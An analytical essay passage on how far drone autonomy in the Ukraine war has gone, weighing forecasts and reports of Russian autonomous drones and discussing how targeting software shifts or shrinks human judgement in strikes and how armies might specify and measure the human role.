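Zaluzhnyi's forecast includes the words "fully or partially". The partial version is almost certain to come true, because software that proposes a target has already taken over part of the decision. The full version would require drones that routinely choose and attack targets with no human decision about any of them, and public evidence from Ukraine falls well short of showing that.

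Azhnyuk seems to have been less confident in another interview at around the same time. The Kyiv Independent reported that he considered full autonomy feasible in one-off demonstrations but saw no sign of "massive deployment". Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone guidance company Sine Engineering, told the newspaper that his company was not pursuing full autonomy. He said Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving cars without making one that people could be sure of.

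Three of the forecasts point to 2027, but they shouldn't count as independent because they draw on the same war and the same developers. Ukraine's leaders and companies also have reasons to make autonomy sound close, since they want allies and customers to pay for it.

The forecasts may come true sooner on the Russian side. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets and doesn't need an operator to authorise the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day. The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* (2026) discussed a report by Bondar claiming that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous uncrewed system.

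Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones that hit Kyiv may not have had this ability, because autonomous guidance can also mean navigating to a place that planners chose before launch.

### Decisions that move and decisions that disappear

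A pilot who flies a drone into a lorry by hand judges that the object is a lorry, that it belongs to the enemy, that it is worth attacking, and that the presence of people nearby does not make the attack wrong. Just before impact, the pilot can check that all of this is still true. Whether the human role is shrinking depends on which of these judgements people still make after software takes over some of the work.

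With lock-on, the pilot still judges the lorry and its surroundings, only a little earlier. If the link then fails, nobody makes the final check. When software proposes the target, it classifies the object first, and the pilot may give less thought to everything else because the software has already drawn a box around the object. When a drone searches a road without a link, planners have decided in advance that military lorries on that road are worth attacking. Developers set the software's confidence threshold months before, and nobody considers who is standing next to the lorry it finds.

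The evidence therefore shows that the human role has shifted and, to some extent, shrunk. In ordinary attacks with lock-on, people still make most of the decisions, but they make them earlier and lose the ability to reconsider during the last part of the flight. They lose more when pilots accept proposals they can't check, and most when drones select targets from a class, which still seems rare in Ukraine. The claim that people decide much less in ordinary attacks than they did in 2023 remains unproven, and it is probably false for crews that have switched to fibre-optic drones.

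An earlier decision can be better, for example when planners have had days to study a fuel depot, but they can't account for a bus that stops outside the depot after the drone has left.

Bode recommends that armies specify what the people involved in an attack are there to do, which might be to answer for the result, correct the software's errors or stop the attack in an emergency. Someone who has to answer for an attack needs to know the software's error rate and the area of the attack, while someone who has to stop it needs a live picture and a working link to the drone. An army that only promises to keep a human in the loop hasn't specified which of these jobs the human has, so it could remove the link and still claim to have kept the promise.

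Ukraine's armed forces could probably measure much of this from their own records. They could check how many strikes began with a software proposal, how far the drone was from the target when the pilot locked on, how often the link then failed, and how many attacks pilots called off. Publishing yearly totals would reveal little to Russia about any particular drone, and it would show whether pilots are still turning down targets.
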